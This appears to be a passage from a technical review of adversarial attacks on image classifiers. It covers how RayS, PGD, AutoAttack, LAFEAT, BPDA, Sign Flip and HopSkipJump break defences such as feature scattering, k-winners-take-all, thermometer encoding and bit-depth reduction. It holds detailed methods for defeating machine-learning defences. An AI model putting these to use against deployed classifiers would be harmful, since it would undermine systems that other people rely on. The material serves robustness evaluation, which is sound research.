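Chen and Gu attacked feature scattering and two other recent training methods, sensible adversarial training and adversarial interpolation. In sensible adversarial training, which they credit to Kim and Wang, the training attack stops once it has found a valid adversarial example. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) also describes a step called sensible reversion, which replaces the attack's final image with the one from the previous iteration. A parameter $c$ controls the method, which becomes ordinary adversarial training with PGD when $c = 0$. Adversarial interpolation, by Zhang and Xu, trains the network on perturbed images paired with altered labels, both produced by interpolation.

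The table gives robust accuracies for 1,000 images, $\epsilon = 0.031$ and up to 40,000 queries.

| Attack | Feature scattering | Sensible adv. training | Adv. interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 91.3% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 20 steps | 72.8% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps | 70.4% | 60.1% | 75.3% |
| PGD, margin loss, 20 steps | 57.2% | 59.7% | 69.2% |
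| PGD, margin loss, 100 steps | 54.8% | 57.9% | 68.9% |
| SignHunter (score-based, cross-entropy) | 67.3% | 61.9% | 73.6% |
| Square Attack (score-based, margin loss) | 55.3% | 58.2% | 69.0% |
| Sign-OPT (hard-label) | 87.1% | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| HopSkipJump (hard-label) | 70.0% | 66.6% | 70.5% |
| RayS (hard-label) | 44.5% | 42.5% | 46.9% |

RayS went below every other attack on all three networks. Against the margin loss with 100 steps, its lead was 10.3 points on feature scattering, 15.4 on sensible adversarial training and 22.0 on adversarial interpolation. These gaps are far too large for sampling noise. (Chen and Gu's headline figure of a 28-point drop for feature scattering compares RayS with 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. With 100 steps the drop is 25.9 points.)

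The ranking of the defences also changed. Under 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, adversarial interpolation had robust accuracy about 25 points higher than plain adversarial training. Under RayS, all three methods did worse than plain adversarial training, which kept 54.0% accuracy.

HopSkipJump clearly beat PGD with cross-entropy loss only on adversarial interpolation, by about 5 points. On feature scattering it was less than half a point ahead of 100-step PGD, and Sign-OPT was always well behind PGD. A hard-label attack therefore has to be strong itself to show that a gradient attack is weak.

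Chen, Zhang and colleagues confirmed the result for feature scattering with a different hard-label attack, Sign Flip, and 100,000 queries. Sign Flip succeeded on 52.3% of images and PGD on 23.2%. Chen and Gu's figures convert to success rates of 51.3% for RayS and 22.9% for PGD. Two groups using separate code found nearly the same gap, so a bug in either test is an unlikely cause. HopSkipJump's success rate again differed greatly between the two tests, at 42.0% in one and 23.3% in the other, but the higher rate was also well above PGD's.

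### Whether the loss is to blame

Chen and Gu blame surrogate losses, such as cross-entropy, which an attack maximises because it can't maximise the number of errors directly. The attack relies on the surrogate loss to rank intermediate images, which are altered but not yet misclassified. If the loss ranks them badly, the attack will waste steps on images that don't lead to a misclassification.

Suppose a network gives two intermediate versions of a cat photograph the same 0.40 probability of "cat". For the first version it gives "dog" 0.39, so a tiny further change would flip the label. For the second it divides the remaining 0.60 equally among nine classes, about 0.07 each. Cross-entropy is 0.92 for both versions because it depends only on the probability of "cat", but the margin loss is −0.03 for the first and −1.79 for the second.

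The margin can also mislead an attack. Suppose one image has a margin of −0.5 but lies on a plateau where the margin never rises above zero within the budget, while another has a margin of −2 but lies next to a region where the margin rises steeply to zero. PGD ranks the first image higher. RayS compares only images on the decision boundary, where one closer to the original image is always better for the attacker.

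PGD's use of cross-entropy explains only part of the gap between its results and those of RayS. On feature scattering, switching PGD to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by 15.6 points, about 60% of the way from PGD's original result to RayS's. Croce and Hein found an average gap between the two losses of only about 4 points across 43 models, so cross-entropy does unusually badly on this defence. The switch covered only 23% of the way on adversarial interpolation and 13% on sensible adversarial training, so something besides cross-entropy was protecting those two networks from PGD.

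The score-based attacks suggest that the problem lies in the loss values themselves. Square Attack uses no gradients, so a defence that only spoils gradients shouldn't stop it, yet its results were within half a point of PGD's with the same margin loss on all three networks. SignHunter likewise stayed within about 3 points of PGD on cross-entropy. Attacks that shared a loss therefore got stuck about equally often, whether or not they used gradients. In this respect, these defences differ from the staircase, where the loss is informative and only its slope is missing.

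Square Attack is also a useful comparison for RayS because both change the image in blocks without using gradients. Square Attack evaluates each change by the margin, while RayS uses the distance to the decision boundary. Square Attack did slightly better than RayS on plain adversarial training, but 11 to 22 points worse on these three networks. This reversal is the best evidence in the paper for Chen and Gu's explanation, although the two attacks also differ in other ways and may have used different numbers of queries.

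Their explanation is partial, as they acknowledge. HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT also minimise distance but mostly did worse than PGD in this test, so a good criterion doesn't help without an efficient search. The argument against surrogate losses applies to any network, yet PGD beat RayS on adversarial training and TRADES. The newer training methods must have changed the loss around each image so that it is less useful for finding adversarial examples. Training against a weak or unusual attack could do this, because the network has to resist only the perturbations it sees during training.

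### What AutoAttack and LAFEAT found

Since PGD was at fault, a better white-box attack should have been able to outperform RayS, and AutoAttack did. The RobustBench leaderboard lists robust accuracies under AutoAttack of about 37% for feature scattering, 36% for adversarial interpolation and 34% for sensible adversarial training, roughly 8 to 10 points lower than RayS's figures. TRADES keeps about 53% under the same test, so it still ranks above these newer defences, as RayS suggested in 2020.

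AutoAttack's rescaled margin loss probably explains part of the difference. In Croce and Hein's comparison on single models, the plain margin was up to 21 points worse than the rescaled one and never more than 5 points better. AutoAttack also targets one wrong class at a time, which may help. The untargeted margin uses whichever wrong class scores highest, and an attack can waste steps when that class keeps changing.

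Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, looked for the weakness inside the network. An image passes through many layers before the network computes its logits, and each layer turns it into a new set of features. Their attack works as follows:

1. The attacker trains an extra classifier on the features from one of the intermediate layers.
2. PGD maximises the loss of that extra classifier instead of the loss at the network's output.
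3. The attacker submits the resulting image to the whole network and checks its label.

Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of this attack on seven defences that had scored well under PGD, including feature scattering, sensible adversarial training and adversarial interpolation. Perturbations that scrambled the features of an early layer often changed the final label too. Their full attack, LAFEAT, adds momentum, a different loss, a shrinking step size and several target classes. They report that it beat the best earlier attacks across a wide range of defences. AutoAttack had already reduced accuracy further than RayS, so an attack stronger than AutoAttack on these networks would too.

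LAFEAT follows gradients, so its success shows that the defended networks did have gradients an attacker could use. Yu and colleagues suggest that a loss can be flat at the network's output even though the features inside the network change sharply. This fits Chen and Gu's view that PGD was maximising the wrong quantity. For these three defences, then, the surprising success of RayS reflected a poorly chosen white-box attack, and a better-chosen one outperformed RayS.

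### How k-winners-take-all breaks the gradient

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, deliberately interfered with gradients. They wanted adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated", meaning that the examples still exist but an attacker who follows gradients can't find them. An attack that doesn't need gradients is therefore the natural test of this design.

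Most networks pass the outputs of each layer through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. K-winners-take-all, or k-WTA, keeps the $k$ largest outputs of the whole layer and replaces all the others with zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Layers differ in size, so the designer fixes a sparsity ratio $\gamma$ instead of $k$. A layer with $N$ outputs keeps $k = \lfloor \gamma N \rfloor$ of them.

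Suppose a layer has the four outputs (3.00, 2.01, 2.00, −1.00) and $k = 2$. K-WTA outputs (3.00, 2.01, 0, 0). If the next layer multiplies these by the weights (1, 2, −2, 1) and adds the products, the result is $3.00 + 4.02 = 7.02$.

A small change to the picture raises the third output from 2.00 to 2.02. This puts it above the second output, so k-WTA passes on (3.00, 0, 2.02, 0). The result is now $3.00 - 4.04 = -1.04$, a shift of more than 8. With ReLU, the same change would have moved the result only from 3.02 to 2.98.

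The gradient before the swap does not reflect the jump. k-WTA has set the third output to zero, so the gradient with respect to that output is also zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow to raise it. The size of the jump depends on the weights of the two outputs that swap, here 2 and −2, and on their value at the swap, here about 2. A smaller $k$ raises the cut-off, so the outputs that swap are larger and the jumps are too. This is one reason Xiao and colleagues prefer small sparsity ratios.

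### Why such a network can still learn

The output of a k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) network is a linear function of the image as long as every layer keeps the same winners. A ReLU network is also made up of linear pieces, but its pieces join at the edges. In a k-WTA network the pieces are disconnected, and a gradient is valid only on the piece where the attacker computes it.

Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide enough layer even a small perturbation changes the set of winners. For a picture with $m$ coordinates, the width has to be at least of the order of

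$$\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the squared size of the perturbation relative to the squared size of the picture, leaving out any part that only rescales the picture. Rescaling the whole picture doesn't change which outputs are largest. The proof covers layers with random weights, as they are before training, and the width it requires is enormous. For a CIFAR-10 picture with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.004$, which is about right for the usual budget, the expression exceeds 100 million. Real layers are much narrower, so measurements on trained networks are better evidence that the jumps are dense.

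Training also relies on gradients, but with respect to the weights instead of the image. Xiao and colleagues argue that jumps are rare as the weights change, because a network has far more weights than an image has coordinates. Their training loss did change smoothly. Networks with a sparsity ratio of 0.2 or less learned slowly, so the researchers started these with a larger ratio and lowered it in small steps, training for two more passes through the data after each step.

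Xiao and colleagues also considered BPDA but knew of no smooth approximation of k-WTA to use with it. They expected that even if one existed, its errors would build up from layer to layer until the gradient was useless.

### Sign Flip on k-winners-take-all

Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that combined k-WTA with adversarial training. The table also includes their results on feature scattering. The last column gives Sign Flip's median for only the images that HopSkipJump broke.

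| Defence | PGD, success | HopSkipJump, success | Sign Flip, success | HopSkipJump, median queries | Sign Flip, median queries | Sign Flip, same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 23.2% | 42.0% | 52.3% | 5,222 | 3,956 | 2,318 |
| k-WTA with adv. training | 33.6% | 35.4% | 74.7% | 2,187 | 3,660 | 688 |

Sign Flip fooled the k-WTA network on 74.7% of images, more than twice as many as PGD did. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 25.3%, whatever its clean accuracy. When the network had adversarial training alone, Sign Flip succeeded on only 41.6% of images, so adding k-WTA seems to have made the network easier to fool.

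Successful Sign Flip attacks on k-WTA took 16,935 queries on average, more than four times the median, because some images needed a great many. An attacker limited to a few thousand queries would have broken perhaps half as many images, and the defence would have looked much better.

HopSkipJump did only slightly better than PGD on this network. Its very short probes capture only the nearest fragment of a boundary full of jumps, much as a gradient captures only one linear piece. Sign Flip makes larger changes to a few coordinates at a time and keeps the ones that work, which may be why the jumps hindered it less. Chen, Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

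### An adaptive attack on k-winners-take-all

Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 published defences, including k-WTA, and broke all of them. They found several faults in Xiao and colleagues' original tests of k-WTA. The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps and never restarted. Two of them, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, minimised L2 distance, although the k-WTA paper measured accuracy under L-infinity. Xiao and colleagues had also treated transfer from an independently trained copy as the strongest black-box attack, and had left out score-based and hard-label attacks.

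Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the gap between the top two logits along a random direction from a test image. The gap stayed almost constant, jumped suddenly to another level and then jumped again, although the image changed by no more than 0.1%.

Their solution was to measure the slope over a distance much longer than one plateau. Let $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ be random perturbations whose coordinates have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The usual estimate of this kind, from $M/2$ pairs of perturbed images, is

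$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\big]\,\delta_j$$

The four-number example shows why this works. When the third output is 2.00, the gradient with respect to it is zero. But the result drops from 7.02 when that output is 1.95 to −1.10 when it is 2.05, and the slope between these two points, about −81, captures that drop.

The formula printed in the appendix of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* averages the gradients at the perturbed images instead. This doesn't match the finite differences described in the text, and it would work less well. In the example, the gradient is 0 on one side of the swap and −2 on the other, so the average is −1, which leaves out the jump.

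Tramèr and colleagues attacked two ResNet-18s with $\gamma = 0.1$ under a budget of 8/255. They used 20,000 perturbations with $\sigma = 8/255$ for each of 100 PGD steps, or about 2 million evaluations per image. Their attack reduced the robust accuracy of the network without adversarial training from the 13.1% claimed by Xiao and colleagues to 0%. For the adversarially trained network, accuracy fell from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

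The adaptive attack therefore reduced robust accuracy far below the upper bound of 25% from the hard-label attack. The two groups may have attacked different networks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. As described in the text, the adaptive attack needs only the loss at each perturbed image, so someone with access to the model's probabilities but not its weights could also run it. It is strong because the attackers knew how the defence works and used that to choose how far apart to take their measurements, and because it used at least 20 times as many evaluations as Sign Flip's limit of 100,000 queries.

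Without adversarial training, k-WTA also did badly against much less demanding attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) compared nine defences using attacks built on substitute networks, some trained on labels from the defended network. On CIFAR-10, k-WTA kept at most 7 percentage points more accuracy than an undefended network under these attacks, and in several tests over 20 points less. Its accuracy on clean images was also 5 points lower.

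Tramèr and colleagues offer a general reason why a masked network can end up weaker than one with adversarial training alone. Adversarial training depends on an attack that reliably finds the network's mistakes, but k-WTA makes PGD unreliable both for attackers and for the defender, who uses it to generate training images. The network then trains mostly on perturbed images that were never close to fooling it, so it gains little protection against an attack that can find images that do fool it.

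## Thermometer encoding and bit-depth reduction

Thermometer encoding and bit-depth reduction are quantisers that replace each pixel's exact brightness with one of a few levels before the image reaches the network. This creates jumps at the input, rather than inside the layers as in a k-winners-take-all network. As with the staircase that Goodfellow placed in front of a network, an ordinary gradient attack computes a gradient of zero.

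A hard-label attacker can use bisection to find the jump between quantisation levels for a single brightness value. But a photograph has thousands of values, so the attacker also has to learn which ones to change and in which direction. In 2020, the Sign Flip Attack fooled classifiers on more than 90% of images, whether they used thermometer encoding or bit-depth reduction. HopSkipJump, which also uses only labels, succeeded on about 13% of images with one defence and 8% with the other.

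### One pixel under each quantiser

Bit-depth reduction stores each brightness value in fewer bits. Photographs normally use 8 bits per value, which allows 256 levels. A common formula for $b$ bits is

$$q_b(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^b - 1)\,x\big)}{2^b - 1}$$

Three bits give eight levels: 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. For a pixel of brightness 0.66, $7 \times 0.66 = 4.62$, which rounds to 5, so the network receives 5/7, or 0.714. It receives the same number for any brightness between 0.643 and 0.786. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) explain in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* that rounding merges many different images into one, which leaves the attacker fewer to choose from.

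Buckman and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, turned each brightness value into a row of zeros and ones. With $l$ levels, entry $k$ of the row is

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad k = 1, \dots, l$$

With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 lies above the first six thresholds (0.1 to 0.6), so its code is 1111110000. Any brightness above 0.6 and up to 0.7 has the same code. A brighter pixel has more ones, like the rising column of a thermometer. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so with ten levels the network receives 30,720 zeros and ones.

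Thermometer encoding is meant to make the network less linear. An ordinary first layer multiplies each brightness value by a weight, so doubling a change doubles its effect on that layer, and thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large effect. A thermometer-encoded network has a separate weight for each entry in a pixel's code, so brightening a pixel from 0.25 to 0.35 can have a very different effect from brightening it from 0.75 to 0.85.

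Both quantisers erase some small changes and magnify others. Under three-bit rounding, raising the pixel from 0.66 to 0.68 has no effect. Lowering it by the same amount, to 0.64, takes it below the rounding threshold of 0.643, so the network receives 0.571 instead of 0.714. A change of 0.02 in the pixel thus becomes a change of 0.143 in the network's input.

### How BPDA gets past a zero gradient

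Each quantiser's slope is zero between jumps and undefined at them. The gradient with respect to a pixel is the gradient at the quantiser's output multiplied by the quantiser's slope, so it is zero almost everywhere, however sensitive the network behind the quantiser is.

To compute a gradient, a program first runs the image forward through the model to get the loss. It then works backwards from the loss to the image, multiplying by the slope of each component on the way. Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the method of Athalye and colleagues, changes only the backward half:

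1. The forward pass uses the real quantiser, so the loss is that of the defended model.
2. The backward pass uses the slope of a similar function that rises gradually.
3. PGD takes a step along the resulting gradient, and the process repeats.

For bit-depth reduction, the replacement can be the identity function, because a rounded image stays close to the original. The identity has a slope of 1, so the attacker computes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one:

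$$\nabla_x L(q(x)) \approx \nabla_z L(z)\big|_{z = q(x)}$$

Suppose this gradient shows that the pixel at 0.66 should be darker, and PGD takes steps of 0.007. The first two steps lower the pixel to 0.653 and 0.646, but the network still receives 0.714. The third step lowers it to 0.639, and the network receives 0.571, whereas ordinary PGD would have left the pixel at 0.66.

Thermometer encoding needs a replacement with $l$ outputs for each pixel value. Athalye and colleagues used

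$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big)$$

At a pixel value of 0.66, the first six outputs fall from 0.56 to 0.06 in steps of 0.1, and the last four are 0. The slope is 1 for the first six and 0 for the others, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the gradients for the six entries that are already 1. This gradient is only approximate, because brightening the pixel would next change the seventh entry, which contributes nothing to the sum. Athalye and colleagues found that such inexact gradients still lead to adversarial examples over many steps, although BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

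(They describe $\tau$ as $\hat\tau$ rounded down. That would turn every entry into 0, because $x - k/l$ is always less than 1. Rounding up gives the correct code.)

When Athalye and colleagues replaced the real quantiser with the gradual function in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, their attack on thermometer encoding was many times less effective. This is probably because the network then receives inputs such as 0.56 and 0.06, although it was trained on codes containing only zeros and ones.

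### The white-box results of 2018

Buckman and colleagues tested their encoding with logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), a white-box attack that searches over the thermometer codes. They also used LS-PGA to produce the training images for an adversarially trained version of the classifier. They reported that their method raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.0% to 79.2%.

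Athalye and colleagues first examined thermometer encoding without adversarial training. At $\epsilon = 0.031$, LS-PGA lowered the network's accuracy only to 50%, while BPDA lowered it to 0%. BPDA still lowered it to 1% at about half that $\epsilon$. Thermometer encoding on its own therefore gave no measurable protection.

Athalye and colleagues reproduced the claimed accuracy of about 80% under LS-PGA for an adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding, but BPDA lowered it to 30%. In the same study, an adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding made the defence worse. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one. K-winners-take-all seems to have weakened adversarial training in much the same way.

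In Buckman and colleagues' own tests, adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered the accuracy of the thermometer-encoded one to 67%. LS-PGA, which had full access to the defended model, lowered it only to 80%. A white-box attack that is weaker than a transfer attack is a sign of gradient masking.

The evidence on bit-depth reduction from 2018 is less direct. Another group had proposed five input transformations for ImageNet classifiers, with bit-depth reduction as one of the baselines. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using the identity on the backward pass, but they give a figure only for the strongest of the five defences. Every targeted attack on that defence succeeded, and its accuracy fell to 0%. (Their text puts the root-mean-square size of the perturbation at 0.05, while their summary table has 0.005, so the budget is uncertain.)

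### Hard-label attacks on the two quantisers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10 and bit-depth reduction on ImageNet, using up to 50,000 queries per image. They presumably used the same perturbation budget as in their other tests on these datasets, 0.031. The median query counts include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Thermometer, success | Thermometer, median queries | Bit depth, success | Bit depth, median queries |
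|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT (hard-label) | 8.0% | 1,285 | 15.1% | 179 |
| Boundary Attack (hard-label) | 11.0% | 134 | 13.5% | 142 |
| HopSkipJump (hard-label) | 13.1% | 310 | 8.4% | 159 |
| Evolutionary attack (hard-label) | 34.1% | 4,459 | 75.3% | 5,626 |
| Sign Flip (hard-label) | 92.3% | 3,386 | 91.2% | 2,100 |
| BPDA (white-box) | 100% | – | 100% | – |

BPDA's 100% suggests that the thermometer-encoded network did not have adversarial training, since BPDA left such a network with 30% accuracy in 2018.

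The quantisers slowed Sign Flip but barely reduced its success rate, which was 95.4% on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 98.2% on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50. Its median on undefended CIFAR-10 was 282 queries, although a limit of 2,000 kept that figure low. HopSkipJump succeeded on 87.1% of images on undefended CIFAR-10 with 2,000 queries, and on 96.1% on undefended ResNet-50 with 20,000. Against the quantisers, it succeeded on far fewer images despite having more queries.

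HopSkipJump's successful attacks took a median of 310 queries on thermometer encoding, enough for about two rounds of the attack, and 159 on bit-depth reduction, enough for about one. These images were already close to the decision boundary, and Sign Flip succeeded on the same images in a median of 132 and 76 queries, respectively.

A few of HopSkipJump's successes came much later. Its successes averaged 5,030 queries on thermometer encoding and 6,664 on bit-depth reduction, so the slower half must have averaged at least 9,700 and 13,000. These late successes raised its success rate by only about 7 and 4 percentage points, respectively, over nearly the whole budget of 50,000 queries. The Boundary Attack made even less progress after the start, with successes averaging 286 and 165 queries, close to their medians.

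### How many pixels cross a threshold

The attacks' formulas suggest why HopSkipJump stalled, though the scores alone don't show the reason. The explanation below is calculated from those formulas and is untested.

A change to a pixel has no effect on the network unless it crosses a threshold. If brightness values are spread evenly and the thresholds are a distance $s$ apart, a change of size $c$ in one direction moves a fraction $c/s$ of pixel values across a threshold (or all of them if $c$ exceeds $s$). The table gives this fraction for a change of 0.031, the full budget, and for a sign flip, a change of 0.062 that moves a value from 0.031 above the original to 0.031 below it, or the reverse.

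| Quantiser | Distance between thresholds | Full step of 0.031 | Sign flip of 0.062 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer, 16 levels | 0.0625 | 50% | 99% |
| Thermometer, 10 levels | 0.1 | 31% | 62% |
| Bit-depth reduction, 3 bits | 0.143 | 22% | 43% |

These settings are examples, and the networks in the 2020 test may have used different ones. With 16 levels, nearly every sign that the Sign Flip Attack flips near the end of its search changes the network's input. At its starting size of 0.004, the attack's other step, which shrinks the perturbation, moves about 6% of the values across a threshold, or roughly 200 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. The label can therefore show whether a change helped.

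HopSkipJump's probes are far smaller. In Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's formula, a probe's L2 length is the current distance divided by the number of coordinates. On CIFAR-10, at a distance of 0.031, a probe has a length of 0.00001 and changes each pixel value by about 0.0000002. With 16 levels and randomly placed pixel values, a change this small moves about 0.0003% of values across a threshold, so fewer than one probe in 100 would change the code of any value.

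Before sending its probes, HopSkipJump runs a binary search that stops where the label changes. Behind a quantiser, the label can change only when some pixel value crosses a threshold, so the search leaves that value right beside its threshold rather than randomly placed. (Several values can cross together, but this doesn't change the argument much.) About half of the probes push the value back across, which restores the original label. The probes therefore give clear information about one value and almost none about the other 3,071.

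In an L-infinity attack, HopSkipJump uses only the signs of its gradient estimate. Here one sign is right and the rest are nearly random, so the attack moves in a nearly random direction. It halves the step until the image is still misclassified, and by then the step may be too short to push other values across their thresholds. The next binary search then ends almost where the previous one did.

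This would also explain why so many successes came early. Probe length is proportional to the distance from the original picture. At a distance of 0.5, about one probe in nine changes the code of some other value, but at 0.031 fewer than one in 100 does, so the probes provide less information as the attack gets closer to the original.

Sign-OPT may stall for a similar reason, since it compares directions that differ only by a small random change. Even a very short step toward the original image can fail near a quantization threshold, so the Boundary Attack may keep shrinking its steps until it stops making progress.

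### How far to trust the explanation

The probe length in the 2020 test is uncertain. In an experiment on probe length, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright used a standard length ten times the one their main formula gives. Even at that length, fewer than one in ten probes would change another value's code. On ImageNet, rounding errors could erase most of a probe of the main formula's length. But HopSkipJump worked well on three undefended ImageNet networks in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' tests, so their implementation may have used longer probes or more precise arithmetic.

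The explanation would fail if the probes were several thousand times longer than the formula implies. With 16 levels, a probe that changed each value by 0.001 would move about 1.6% of the values, or about 49, across a threshold. From that, the attacker could learn something about many pixels at once.

Rerunning HopSkipJump with longer probes would test this explanation directly. If it is right, the attack's success rate should rise once each probe changes a fair number of codes. Tramèr and colleagues used the same remedy against k-winners-take-all by measuring the slope over a distance longer than one plateau. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tried probes 10 and 100 times longer and shorter than their standard length. The standard length gave the most accurate normals on average, but a length that suits a smooth boundary may be much too short for a quantised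 one.

Another experiment in the same HopSkipJump paper is the strongest evidence against a simple version of the explanation. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright put a one-bit quantiser in front of a random forest and trained it on MNIST. The quantiser set pixels above a threshold to 1 and all others to 0. Neither component has a useful gradient, but HopSkipJump succeeded under L2. With the threshold at 0.1, about 96% of its adversarial examples were within an L2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. With the threshold at 0.5, it took 25,000 queries to reach 99% at the same distance. The Boundary Attack had a median distance of 5 after 25,000 queries.

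The difference between the norms could account for this. In an L2 attack, HopSkipJump keeps the sizes of the estimated coordinates as well as their signs. With 100 probes, the estimate for the one pixel beside its threshold is about eight times the typical noise in any other coordinate. If the attack is at a distance of 3 in its first round, its first step moves that pixel by about 0.8 and a typical other pixel by 0.1. The L2 attack can therefore settle one pixel at a time, while the L-infinity version moves all of them equally.

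An attacker can also make large changes to a few pixels of a digit. Over 91% of MNIST pixels are either below 0.1 or above 0.9, so they need a change of at least 0.4 to cross a threshold of 0.5. An L2 budget of 3 allows up to 56 such pixels to change by 0.4 each. The usual L-infinity budget of 0.3 is too small to move any of them across the threshold, so Chen, Jordan and Wainwright left L-infinity attacks out of this experiment. A quantiser can therefore give real protection when nearly all pixels are far from its thresholds, but photographs have pixels at every brightness, so many lie close to a threshold.

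### A failed hard-label attack is weak evidence

Suppose a developer had tested thermometer encoding only with HopSkipJump. A success rate of 13.1% would have looked excellent beside the 34.0% that the same attack achieved on plain adversarial training. The developer would have preferred thermometer encoding, although BPDA broke every image behind it and only 50.9% of the images on the adversarially trained network. Sign Flip ranked the two correctly, with 92.3% and 41.6%. (The attacks had 100,000 queries on adversarial training and 50,000 on thermometer encoding, but HopSkipJump gained so little after the first few hundred queries that the difference hardly matters.)

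The developer would have had good reason to choose HopSkipJump. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright recommended it as a first test of new defences and wrote that masked gradients and non-differentiable components were no barrier to it. Besides the random forest, they had tested it on defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first network's output probabilities and masks the gradients that some white-box attacks use. On MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86% of images after 1,000 queries and on 99% after 50,000. But distillation has no quantiser to hide the effect of short probes, so success against it doesn't guarantee success against a defence that does.

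Sign Flip's successful attacks show that the thermometer network's robust accuracy is at most 7.7% of its clean accuracy. HopSkipJump's failures on the same network do not show that it resists other attacks.

Two features of the results could have warned the developer before anyone tried BPDA or Sign Flip. First, success stopped rising abruptly. On a robust network, it usually continues to rise for thousands of queries, and HopSkipJump's median on adversarial training was 4,450. A median of 310 queries with a limit of 50,000 suggests that the attack got stuck. Second, the evolutionary attack broke 75.3% of images behind bit-depth reduction, nine times as many as HopSkipJump, so at least one of the two was performing poorly. Athalye and colleagues advise running several attacks and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

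### A score-based attack on bit-depth reduction

Lapid and colleagues tested three-bit reduction with QuEry Attack, a score-based attack that receives the model's logits. It keeps a population of 70 altered images and improves them over many generations:

1. Each starting image has vertical stripes one pixel wide, with every colour value in a stripe raised or lowered by $\epsilon$.
2. The attack scores each image by its margin, the true class's logit minus the highest wrong one, plus a penalty for L2 length. Lower scores are better.
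3. It keeps the best image, mixes pixels from pairs of low-scoring images, and shifts random squares of pixels by up to $2\epsilon$, within the budget.

The test used an Inception-v3 network, 200 images and a limit of about 84,000 queries. At a perturbation budget of 6/255, or 0.024, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of ImageNet images and 96.0% of CIFAR-10 images. The median number of queries was 145 for ImageNet and 72 for CIFAR-10, so about half of the CIFAR-10 attacks succeeded with little more than the starting population.

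Bit-depth reduction did not slow the attack down. On undefended Inception-v3 networks, with the same budget, QuEry Attack had success rates of 99.5% and 91.0%, with median query counts of 276 and 428. The 5-point difference on CIFAR-10 is only about twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that rounding made attacks succeed more often. The drop in queries is larger. Rounding may reduce the number of queries needed by magnifying the changes that get through. At a budget of 0.024, about 16% of values cross a threshold, but each of those jumps by 0.143. The perturbation that reaches the network then has about 2.5 times the L2 norm of the one the attacker made.

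QuEry Attack's success can't be due only to its not using gradients, the reason Lapid and colleagues give. HopSkipJump doesn't use the model's gradients either, and it succeeded on only 8.4% of images defended by bit-depth reduction. QuEry Attack has two other advantages. It makes changes as large as the budget allows, so many pixels cross a threshold at once. It also receives logits, so it can detect progress long before the label changes.

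The two tests used different networks and budgets, so they can't measure how much each advantage contributes. Sign Flip reached 91.2% with only labels, which suggests that large changes account for much of the success. The logits probably account for more of the difference in speed. Sign Flip needed a median of 2,100 queries, about 14 times as many as QuEry Attack, even though its presumed budget of 0.031 was larger.

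## Known, guessed and random input transformations

Cropping, resizing and JPEG compression, like three-bit rounding, turn many different pictures into the same one. Most deployed systems routinely use at least one of them, though not as a defence. In 2017, Brendel and colleagues argued that hard-label attacks cope with simple defences better than gradient-based or score-based attacks do. But Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini found in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2022) that a single routine transformation can make hard-label attacks up to seven times less effective.

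An attacker who knows the transformation can recover much of this loss. A transformation that changes at random with every query creates a different problem, because the classifier can return different labels for the same picture.

### What a crop hides from the attacker

Suppose a system accepts pictures of 4 by 4 pixels but passes only the central 2 by 2 pixels to the network. The other 12 pixels have no effect on the label. An attacker who doesn't know this and tests the pixels one at a time wastes 12 of every 16 queries.

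The attacker also makes the perturbation larger than necessary. Changing all 16 pixels by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.4, but the network receives only four of those changes, which have a length of 0.2. Leaving the border unchanged would have the same effect at half the distance. Under an L-infinity limit, the useless changes use up queries but don't add distance.

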